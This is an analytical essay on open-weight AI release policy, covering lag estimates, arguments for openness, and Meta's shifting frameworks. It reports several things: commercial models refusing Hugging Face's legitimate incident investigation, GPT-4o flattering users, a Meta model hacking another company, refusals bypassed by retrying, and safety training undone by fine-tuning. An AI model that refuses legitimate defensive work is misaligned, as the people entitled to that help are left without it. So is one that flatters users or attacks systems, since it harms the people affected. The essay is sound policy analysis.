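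Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told NDTV that some models were already superhuman in particular fields but struggled with things people find easy, and that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. LeCun describes the same uneven abilities but expects the opposite outcome. The claim that language models are a dead end remains unsettled, and it still has little bearing on misuse.

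### From closed models to open ones

The companies behind Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Claude and the agents that attacked Hugging Face all keep their models' weights private. The argument about Llama therefore depends on how soon anyone will be able to download an equally capable model.

Researchers estimate the open-weight lag by finding the earliest closed model that did about as well as a new open-weight model and measuring the time between their release dates. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at about four months. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured in 2025.

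The two ends of AISI's range come from its two kinds of test. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. On one of these networks, The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI regards the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

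Open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For the price of one attempt with Claude, an attacker could make about seventy with DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model is less capable, and did worse on The Last Ones than a mid-range Claude model released seven months earlier, but the extra attempts make up for some of that if nobody notices the failures. The model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

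AISI measured only hacking for these figures, and it warns against drawing inferences about other abilities. It also says the result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag did hold, models as capable as those two would have become available for download between August and November 2026.

The newest evidence is mixed. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have since tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which makes it the new leader among open-weight models, but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It could not manage the hardest stages of turning a software flaw into a working attack. It helped with everything the testers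 asked, and its safeguards blocked none of the requests. Moonshot had announced that it planned to release the weights at the end of July, about three months after the April jumps, so a shortfall is to be expected given a lag of four months or more.

The claim that present models are weak is therefore somewhat more likely to be true of open models than of closed ones, for a few months at a time. By mid-2026 nobody had reported an open-weight model completing one of AISI's long attacks, but on individual skills the best open-weight models matched what the best closed models could do in February.

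The comparison is harder to make for biology. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. If open-weight models trail in biology by roughly the lags that Epoch AI and AISI have measured, today's best open models are at least as good as the ones tested. The trial would then be a fair guide to what a novice could do with an open model now, and its finding would be mildly reassuring. AISI's warning applies here, though, because nobody can infer the lag in biology from a test of hacking. The lag in mathematics is uncertain too, so a downloadable model may match Astra's two Erdős proofs within half a year or take much longer.

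People did learn to live with spam, as LeCun says, but they had years to do it. AISI estimates that network defenders have about half a year between when a closed model gains an ability and when anyone can download a model that has it.

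## Which arguments for open weights do not need the models to be weak?

If downloadable models will soon be able to carry out serious attacks, the case for publishing weights can't depend on the models being weak. Many people were looking for another argument in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had rattled Silicon Valley and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic did not sign, and in a post it published in late July, Amodei denied wanting a ban and explained where he disagreed with the letter. Zuckerberg published a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*,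 on 10 August.

These documents and LeCun's and Zuckerberg's earlier statements together contain six arguments for open weights. Only one needs the limitation thesis, but each of the other five needs something else.

### Public scrutiny, as with Linux

In his 2024 essay Zuckerberg compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can read Linux's code, so many people look for faults in it. He wrote again in August 2026 that open systems have proved more secure because more people can find weaknesses and users can easily move to the latest version. The companies behind the open letter apply this to AI and add that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

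The argument that open weights allow outside scrutiny does not require weak models. A hidden fault can do more damage in a strong model, so scrutiny becomes more valuable as models improve.

However, the comparison with Linux holds only when users want the repair. The owner of a server fixes a security hole in Linux because it lets intruders into his own machine. Similarly, a clinic using a model that gives bad medical advice wants a better version. But if a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, someone exploiting that will keep the old copy. So scrutiny helps with accidents but does little about misuse. Zuckerberg seems to have seen this in 2024, when he used the Linux argument for unintentional harm and a different one for intentional harm.

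Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks they are at least as likely to make them harder to develop. Neither he nor the signatories offer measurements, and the known cases support both views. Outside testers did not need GPT-4o's weights to discover that it flattered its users, and OpenAI could then withdraw it for everyone. But Lermen and colleagues needed Llama 2's weights to show how cheaply someone can undo its safety training, which is useful to any company worried that its own weights could be stolen.

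Zuckerberg now goes further, writing that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal AI agents, developers will have solved alignment. He defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals. Scrutiny on that scale would probably expose agents that disobey their owners, but it would not stop a fraudster from using an obedient one. Zuckerberg allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", but people who download the weights can remove them.

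### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun told TIME in 2024 that society should open powerful AI as widely as possible "so that the bad guys always trail behind". In an essay that July, Zuckerberg wrote that large institutions would have the computing power to keep criminals in check. In August 2026 he argued that one person with a superhuman hacking AI could break into almost anything, but that if everybody had one, they would use it to harden their own systems.

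This argument needs strong models, because a model too weak to hurt anyone is also too weak to defend anyone.

LeCun's version has a gap, because publishing a model doesn't make attackers trail behind. They can download the same file on the same day, so they trail only if they have fewer computers, less skill or worse models. Zuckerberg relies mainly on computing power, but he adds that defenders will "in some cases" have more advanced models too. He also proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets them. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, likewise expects the best closed models to give society about six months to prepare for what open ones will do. A head start like this exists only while the strongest models stay closed, so the most convincing form of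 the argument for openness depends on some developers withholding their models.

TIME's interviewer raised a different objection: police and armies can check criminals because they have a monopoly on force, and openly released AI would end that monopoly. LeCun answered that anyone in the United States can buy a gun. Asked whether that was going well, he said he thought guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That was probably true in 2024, but it is odd to defend open access to AI by comparing it to gun ownership and then say that guns are dangerous.

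Whether good AI can counter bad AI depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much each side has to invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the idea to military studies and credits Garfinkel and Dafoe with applying it to cybersecurity in 2019. The balance may differ between kinds of attack.

**Hacking.** Software defenders have one great advantage, which is that they can copy a patch to every machine. Attackers have several advantages, since they need only one way in, can easily try again after failing, and don't have to keep anything running while they work. A hospital, by contrast, installs patches slowly because it has to check that they won't stop its equipment. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling by Potter and colleagues in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers have the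 advantage, at least in the short term.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested the claim that attackers must win by having AI agents attack and defend machines in live contests, with points for keeping services up. It found no significant difference between the two sides when a defence counted as successful only if the machine kept working. This is a useful counterexample, although, as with the uplift trials, the test may have missed a real difference. The contests also included no defender comparable to a hospital with old software and two technicians.

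*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about organisations like that, and notes that there are already more weaknesses than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If attackers are short of labour, a model that supplies labour will lead to more break-ins even if it never finds a new weakness. Giving the same model to the hospital helps only if somebody there has time to use it.

The best real case for the argument comes from the attack on Hugging Face, whose staff wanted to use AI to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 entries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an intruder. Fortune (2026) later reported that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished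 in hours a job that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

Zuckerberg cites the case as an example of a company using open models to patch vulnerabilities, but Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack. Hugging Face also says its experience is no argument against safeguards on commercial models. Still, the open model gave Hugging Face help that closed models had refused, and the attackers were running on OpenAI's closed models. Commercial providers could prevent such refusals by vetting investigators in advance and lifting the safeguards for them, but in July nobody had arranged that for Hugging Face.

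Biology is the clearest case in which defence may not keep pace. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Some invented numbers show why more computing power might not help. Suppose an attack takes 300 days of planning and working out what went wrong, plus 60 days of unavoidable laboratory work. A vaccine takes 30 days to design and 300 days to test and manufacture. Now give both sides a model that does the thinking ten times faster:

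| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 300 + 60 = 360 days | 30 + 60 = 90 days |
| Vaccine | 30 + 300 = 330 days | 3 + 300 = 303 days |

The attacker can now make four attempts in the time one used to take, and after a successful attempt the public still waits 300 days for a vaccine. The wait would be as long even if the defenders had a hundred times as many computers as the attacker and designing the vaccine took no time. Extra intelligence helps the side whose work is mostly thinking, and vaccine makers spend most of their time on trials and manufacturing. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until that December.

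Zuckerberg's partial answer is that governments should control dangerous physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and approve new treatments faster. Both would help, and the example would look quite different if regulators and factories cut the 300 days to 60. But laws and factories would then be restraining the attacker, whether or not anyone had published the weights.

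He also suggests waiting for evidence. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much damage with them, he writes, so society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Alexander argues similarly that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that the first small attack will frighten governments into banning open weights. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare that a large attack may become possible before any small one happens. Another weakness is that a ban after the first attack would stop the next release but leave every earlier copy in circulation, so waiting is reasonable only if the models already published by then are still fairly harmless.

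### Power and culture

LeCun's main argument for openness has always been about who controls AI. He told TIME that AI assistants would come to supply nearly everything people read and learn, and that one company on the West Coast could not provide this for the world, just as it could not write Wikipedia. He thinks people need many different assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. The letter's signatories argue that open weights lower prices and stop customers becoming dependent on one supplier. Alexander describes the worry about control as a choice between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs".

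The argument about centralisation doesn't depend on the models being weak, and it becomes stronger as AI becomes more important. Some of its supporters oppose Meta. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business model, agreed with Zuckerberg about the dangers of centralisation, but added that if everyone ends up running AI that Meta designed, even fully open AI, "then we will have lost".

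The argument shows a benefit but sets no upper bound on the harm. If a release would add 10,000 expected deaths, as in the earlier invented example, accepting the argument for diversity would not change that number. Someone has to weigh the benefit against the harm. LeCun does so in a way, since he considers concentration the greater danger, but he concludes this partly because he puts the danger of misuse near zero.

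It is also unclear that diversity requires publishing the most dangerous models. A newspaper reader in Senegal or a small firm in Ohio could do very well with an open model that can't hack into a bank. LeCun replied at the United Nations in June 2026 that "people will just use the best system that's around". If the best systems are closed, most people will use those, and the open ones will have little effect. This is a good reply, but it means his argument requires open models to stay at or near the frontier, where the risk is greatest.

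He thinks an international project could get them there. According to the transcript published by the United Nations, he is promoting Project Tapestry, in which each country would train a shared model on its own texts and computers and send the others only the resulting weights. He said he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea and that it "didn't quite fly".

At the Senate hearing of September 2023, Jeffrey Ding took a middle course and preferred keeping powerful models behind an API. Ding studies how well countries spread inventions through their economies, and he thinks America does this much better than China. LeCun had just praised this work and used it to argue for openness. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records that Warner then asked Ding whether open release would let China's military and intelligence services learn from American models. Ding replied that an API would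 still let researchers experiment with the model, while the company, and potentially the government, could set rules for its use. Chinese developers, for example, couldn't use ChatGPT.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes the academic version of this idea, "structured access", and attributes it to Toby Shevlane's work. Warner's worry proved justified in a small way when Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT from Llama 2. Offering Llama 2 only through an API could have made this much harder.

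The objection to Ding's arrangement is that it leaves a gatekeeper in charge, a problem Hugging Face ran into. Governments can limit a gatekeeper's power through audits, competition law and rules on whom it may refuse, much as they do with banks and telephone companies. Zuckerberg's thought experiments fit this solution rather well. He imagines a court system in which one person has a superintelligent lawyer, and then a fairer one in which everybody does. An app could give everybody such a lawyer without anyone downloading its weights.

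### Thieves will take closed weights anyway

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a model fits on a thumb drive, foreign spies are good at stealing, and most technology companies are poorly defended. He concluded that if all models were closed, a few big firms and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while universities and start-ups would go without.

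The argument that closed models will be stolen anyway assumes that they are worth stealing, so it does not need them to be weak. It is a fair argument about rivalry between states. It works badly for misuse, because a government that steals a model has strong reason to keep it from everyone else, including fraudsters and doomsday cults. Suppose a company puts the chance of thieves stealing its model and posting it online at one in five, and a public copy would add 10,000 expected deaths. Keeping the weights closed would then add about 2,000 expected deaths, while publishing them would add all 10,000, so the risk of theft is a reason to improve security rather than to publish the model.

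LeCun made a softer version of the argument in Geneva in July 2025. Asked whether openness helped China, he said that under restrictions rivals would "still get access—just with a delay", according to Observer, and that America would lose what it learns from everyone else's work. That loss is a real disadvantage of secrecy. But he seems to have conceded more than he intended by mentioning the delay, because a delay of a few months gives network defenders time to repair their systems.

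In 2026 the argument has shifted from theft to distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Amodei says that Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale and that it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. His company sells the models being copied, so he has an interest in the dispute. Zuckerberg, who wants to build open models, thinks people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. Either way, distillation gives the copier a somewhat weaker model some months later, which is again a delay.

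### Others already publish

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the most influential version of this argument in July 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He was objecting to safeguards and cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. The same reasoning applies to weights, because Moonshot published K3's on 27 July (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026) and no American decision can withdraw them.

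The marginal-risk argument holds even for a dangerous model, as long as the danger already exists. Another model adds no marginal risk if it helps an attacker no more than K3 does.

The defence that someone else has already released an equally capable model works only for a follower, because the first company to publish a model at that level adds the whole increase in risk. British and American government testers found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, so a company that published a model as good as those would be going first, even after Moonshot's release of K3. Meta was in that position in July 2024, when it advertised Llama 3.1 405B as the first open model at the frontier, a claim that ruled out this defence.

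What other companies publish also depends partly on what the leaders do. According to Observer, Llama's design contributed to the rise of DeepSeek. If an American release helps a Chinese laboratory build its next model, and American companies then cite that model to justify another release, the risk grows even though each company can say it was only keeping up.

The best reply is that Chinese laboratories don't seem to need an American example. Moonshot's K3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model the government testers had seen, so Moonshot was not following anybody. American restraint might have slowed Moonshot a little, but nobody knows how much. Amodei concludes that safety tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten it too.

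### The printing press

LeCun's newest argument is a comparison with the printing press. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he used it at VivaTech against an American move to block foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. He repeated it a few days later at the United Nations, where he called limiting access to AI for security reasons "medieval obscurantism". The two Anthropic models are closed, so the comparison is about who may use AI, not specifically about publishing weights.

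The comparison between open models and the printing press depends on the claim that models add no new knowledge. A printing press copies what somebody has written, but it can't answer a reader's questions, find out why an experiment failed or carry out a book's instructions. If a language model only passes on existing knowledge, the comparison is fair, and restricting models looks like restricting books. According to an attendee's summary, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (Richardson, 2026), LeCun added that today's language models are not dangerous because they are not yet smart, and that getting hold of a recipe is different from building a weapon.

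But in the same speech LeCun made an exception for coding and mathematics. He said language models are smart in these fields and can "invent new things a little bit", because a computer can check whether a new program or theorem is correct. Hacking is a kind of coding, so by his own account the comparison is weakest for hacking, where there is the most evidence of danger.

His defenders could give up the claim about knowledge and say that the press also did great harm. Printers spread manuals for hunting witches and propaganda for religious wars, yet hardly anyone now wishes that rulers had suppressed printing. This is a better argument, but it is now a claim that a technology's benefits outweigh its harms. A bad book also has to persuade many readers before it kills anyone, which gives other people time to write against it, whereas a virus can kill without persuading anyone.

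### What each argument has to assume

| Argument | Does it survive if models can do serious harm? | What it then has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Public scrutiny | Yes, for accidents | Users want the repairs and install them |
| Good AI checks bad AI | For some kinds of attack | Defenders can act as fast as attackers, and have more computing power or earlier access to better models. This is plausible for well-run software companies, doubtful for hospitals and more doubtful for pandemics |
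| Power and culture | Yes, as a benefit | The benefit outweighs a harm that somebody has estimated, and neither weaker open models nor regulated access would secure most of it |
| Thieves will take closed weights | Hardly, for misuse | Thieves would soon pass the weights on to everyone, and better security would not stop them |
| Others already publish | Yes, for a follower | An equally dangerous model is already public, and the new release will not help anyone build a worse one |
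| The printing press | No | Models only pass on what people already know. Without that, it becomes a claim that the benefits outweigh the harms |

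## Did Meta itself treat open release as conditional on weak models?

Zuckerberg had told Patel in April 2024 that Meta would judge each release separately and hold back a model whose abilities had changed qualitatively. That promise committed Meta to very little, since Meta alone would decide what counted as such a change. In February 2025 Meta issued its Frontier AI Framework, a set of written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release (Meta, 2025). Under these rules, Meta could publish a model only if the model gave little help with certain kinds of attack.

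Meta's decision to set risk thresholds for releasing models was not entirely voluntary. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but pointed out that the company had already promised such thresholds at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

### How the 2025 framework sorted models

Meta began with six disasters it wanted to prevent, three involving hacking and three involving chemical or biological weapons. They included automated fraud that does widespread economic damage, and small groups with modest skills making known weapons of medium impact. For each disaster, Meta described "threat scenarios", the ways an attacker might bring it about, and planned to test how much a model would help the attacker.

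Meta used the answer to put a model in one of three tiers. A "critical" model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta would stop developing it until it found adequate safeguards. A "high" model gave significant uplift towards a scenario but did not fully enable it. The instruction for that tier was "Do not release", and only a core research team could use the model. A "moderate" model gave no significant uplift, and Meta could release it.

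Meta judged models by uplift, much as Zuckerberg had proposed in his 2024 essay, but it set no numerical threshold for "significant" uplift. It acknowledged in a footnote that the science of evaluation could not yet measure uplift definitively, so senior managers would decide with advice from experts, which left them a lot of discretion. Meta had already reported "no significant uplift" from Llama 3 without publishing how large an effect its trial could have detected.

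The Center for AI Policy also objected that the framework covered only misuse. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, described the threshold for hacking as "very high" and the planned safeguards as unpromising. The first hacking scenario did require a model to break into a fully patched company with the best available defences, so a model that could only break into poorly secured hospitals would not have met it.

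The safeguards Meta listed were also poorly suited to open weights. They included fine-tuning, misuse filters, blocking users by location and releasing a model in stages. Of these, only staged release would still help once a model had been downloaded, because it would give defenders some time to prepare beforehand.

### The July 2025 memo and LeCun's departure

At the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg published a memo on "personal superintelligence", an AI more capable than people that would help each person pursue their own goals. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his warning that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about the risks and "careful about what we choose to open-source". He still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible.

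Zuckerberg had said in 2023 that Meta would have to reconsider openness if AI became superintelligent. By 2025 he thought that point was close. The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* quotes a memo in which he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta had begun to see its systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. Together, these statements are the clearest evidence that he regarded openness as a policy for limited models, but he did not connect that view to any test. The framework is for assessing what a particular model adds to a particular attack, while the memo was about systems that nobody had built or measured.

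LeCun left in late 2025, some months after the memo, so his departure cannot have caused the change. His case for openness went beyond company policy. In the memo, Zuckerberg expected AI to become very powerful and grew more cautious about openness, while LeCun had told senators that human-level AI would be too dangerous to keep proprietary. LeCun's main argument is about who controls AI, so he thinks the case for openness gets stronger as models improve. Proof that current models were dangerous would defeat one of his arguments but not this one. Under the 2025 framework, the same proof would have required Meta to keep the model inside the company until it had reduced the danger.

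### Muse Spark and the rewritten rules

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had received a "middling reaction". Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include open models.

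The day before, the company had replaced its framework with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the instructions for every tier changed:

| Tier | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

"Mitigations" are safeguards that must reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The 2025 rules had also told staff to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk, so the change is smaller than the labels suggest. But a company that follows the label "Deploy with mitigations" starts by assuming it will release a dangerous model.

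Meta soon needed the new wording. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a variant of Muse Spark, says that tests of both models without safeguards could not rule out "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons. Meta rated the variant "moderate or lower" when run with safeguards as a chat service inside its own assistant. Relying on safeguards in this way is reasonable for a hosted model. At the launch of Muse Spark, Meta credited the model's refusals to filtering the training text, safety training, and guardrails around the system. Only the filtering is likely to give much protection once the weights are public.

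In other respects Meta made the rules stricter. A model now counts as high if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning it is a material factor. The first hacking scenario now involves a target with security typical of its kind, so it covers the hospital again. Meta also added loss of control, which the Center for AI Policy had found missing.

The 2026 rules also partly fixed the baseline. In 2025, the rules covered a disaster only if nobody could bring it about "with existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' models. The 2026 wording adds "without access to general-purpose AI", so Meta can no longer exclude a disaster just because a rival's model already makes it possible. But Meta still defines uplift studies as comparisons with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", so a model no more dangerous than its rivals would show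 no uplift.

Meta now rates a model's hacking risk as moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75 per cent of the simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Meta gives a model that does better harder tests before deploying it. One example of a high result is an end-to-end attack on a company-sized network that sets off no alarms. Avoiding alarms makes this a demanding standard. AISI's simulated networks, which the best models began to complete in April, do not penalise a model for setting them off.

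The best part of the revision concerns open weights. Before publishing a model, Meta will assume that attackers can retrain it, and will train it on the dangerous subject in question to estimate the most it could do. Meta also promises to update its safety report when it opens a closed model.

The sample pass mark for biology fits poorly with this. A model might pass if it refuses or answers safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a test of weapons-related questions, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers try to trick it. It could therefore pass even if tricks worked up to 60 per cent of the time, which is little protection for a model that anyone can download.

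### The August essay and the return to open weights

Zuckerberg's essay of 10 August 2026 changed the emphasis again. In an interview about it, reported in Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people were discussing. LeCun had said much the same to Fridman in 2024. A year after warning that superintelligence would require care about openness, Zuckerberg had moved much closer to the view of LeCun, who had by then left Meta.

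With the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models that can run on a laptop. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta distilled them from the closed Muse Spark. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, "in coming weeks", as Axios put it. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them.

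Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that one of Meta's models had hacked another company days before the essay came out. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that wants a pause in advanced AI development, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable.

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that uses 42 billion of them for each token. Two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can hold it, so a user doesn't need a data centre. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as the promised version, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model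 for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) confirms the date.

Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met its thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Because open weights cannot be recalled once they are released, a report published afterward cannot change the decision.

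Meta's earlier tests make the result surprising. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) recorded that Meta could not rule out "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons or for hacking if the model had no safeguards. The open version of the later Muse Spark 1.2 could have met the thresholds in a few ways. It might have done worse on the dangerous tasks than Meta feared version 1.1 would. Filtering might have kept enough dangerous material out of the training text to leave a lasting gap in the model's knowledge. Or Meta might have relied on the extra safety training, which would be the least reassuring explanation, since fine-tuning can undo it. PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on the day the model was released. Tests on a copy that Meta had deliberately retrained to misbehave would help distinguish these cases, and the April framework calls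 for such tests.

Meta could also have defended the release without claiming the model was weak. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports Meta's benchmark results, in which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test against 85 for Kimi K3, though it did better at choosing and using tools. Anyone could already download K3, so the added risk may have been small. But a test of ordinary coding is a weak guide to a model's hacking ability and provides almost no evidence about its abilities in biology.

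Meta does not mention the board in its announcement. The April framework left the decision on each model to the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk, and gave the board only general oversight, so the August promise would be a real change. The promise's value depends partly on how independent the directors are, and Zuckerberg can replace them because he holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes.

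### Why Meta closed its models and opened them again

Zuckerberg's memo and the April tests, which could not rule out a high risk in biology, support the safety explanation for the closed release of Muse Spark, but they fit the reopening badly. By July the tests could not rule out a high risk in two areas, up from one, yet a month later Meta promised to publish the weights of the next version. Better safeguards could explain this, but in August Zuckerberg defended openness mainly by arguing that concentrated power was the bigger danger.

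Meta's financial interest explains the closed release at least as well. In 2024 Meta did not sell access to its models, so Zuckerberg could say, as Nolan quotes him, that publishing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". By 2026 Meta did sell access. Jewish World Review's *Zuckerberg AI* describes how, after Llama underwhelmed Silicon Valley, Meta turned to models that it could keep proprietary and charge for.

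DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* lists a price of $1.25 for sending the model a million tokens, or $0.10 for developers who let Meta train on their requests and the answers. Meta gets neither money nor text from a person who runs the model at home. Meta therefore had a good commercial reason to keep Muse Spark closed, but that doesn't explain why it published a version of 1.2 about two months after it began selling access to that model.

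Competition explains that better. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* points to pressure from fast-improving Chinese open-weight models. Zuckerberg gave a version of this explanation when he wrote that American open models should be the best in the world and asked Washington to remove obstacles. A company that trails the leaders loses less by publishing its weights, because customers who want the best closed model already buy it from someone else, and it gains outside developers and a political cause.

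Meta most likely closed its models mainly for commercial reasons and reopened them mainly for competitive ones, while its safety rules affected how it released them, for example through the extra training. This is an inference from dates and incentives, since outsiders don't know what Meta's leaders said to one another. Better evidence that safety concerns decided a release would be a model that Meta had strong commercial reasons to publish but withheld because of its test results. Arab 48 reports that Meta still offers Muse Wonder, its strongest family of models, only through its own services, but concern about either safety or revenue would explain that.

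## What conditions on release have been proposed for models that could do serious harm?

Meta wrote its own conditions for publishing weights and judged whether its own models met them. Officials, researchers and rival companies have suggested others, most of which apply before release because a developer can do little once the weights are out. LeCun would not restrict the weights and would do the safety work elsewhere.

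### Withhold the weights above a threshold

To set a threshold, a developer or regulator chooses a harm, such as break-ins at company networks, a test that serves as a proxy for it, and the score at which a model would help attackers too much. The developer runs the test before release. If the model scores above the threshold, the developer withholds the weights and offers the model only through its own servers.

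On 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2, Amodei proposed to the Senate that every powerful new model, including those from his own company, Anthropic, should have to "pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Outside testers and government security experts would take part in the testing.

Bengio, who testified beside him, worried that anyone could cheaply turn a published model into a propaganda troll. He suggested a blunter measure, that governments stop companies from releasing more large models of this kind. The third witness, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed compulsory recalls of systems that break certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Since nobody can recall published weights, a company could safely publish a model under Russell's rule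 only if it was sure that no user would ever get it to break the rules.

Any threshold for release depends on testing. Amodei told the senators that testers could not easily find everything bad a system might do without first giving it to many users, "which is what creates the risk". So a developer that publishes weights has to leave a safety margin for faults its testers missed.

A threshold also has to apply to everyone who can build such a model. Bengio thought governments could act because very few companies could build one. Three years later, Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek are publishing strong models from outside the reach of American law, so Amodei now wants the tests to be global.

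### Test the model with its safeguards gone

People can remove a published model's refusals, so one proposed condition is that the developer first try to make a copy of the model as dangerous as possible, test that copy, and use the results to decide whether to release the model. Meta promised in April 2026 to do this before publishing weights.

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with o3, one of its closed models, and with open-weight models from other companies. The altered copies did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology they may have been slightly ahead of the other open models, but on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close.

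OpenAI wrote that these results contributed to its decision to publish. But the margin was thinner than it looks, because less than three weeks earlier OpenAI had begun, as a precaution, to treat a closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High capability in biology. If open models trail closed ones by months, the same test on a later open model could easily produce results that weigh against publishing.

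The method needs testers who are at least as good as the attackers. OpenAI's engineers are better at training models than almost any criminal, so their result was probably a fair upper estimate of what attackers could do in 2025, but not in later years, when attackers will have better tools. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason not to try too hard to make it dangerous, because a weak attempt produces a reassuring score. OpenAI's use of outside experts to review its method helps, but it would help more to give outsiders the weights before release so they could make their own attempt.

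### Leave the dangerous material out of the training text

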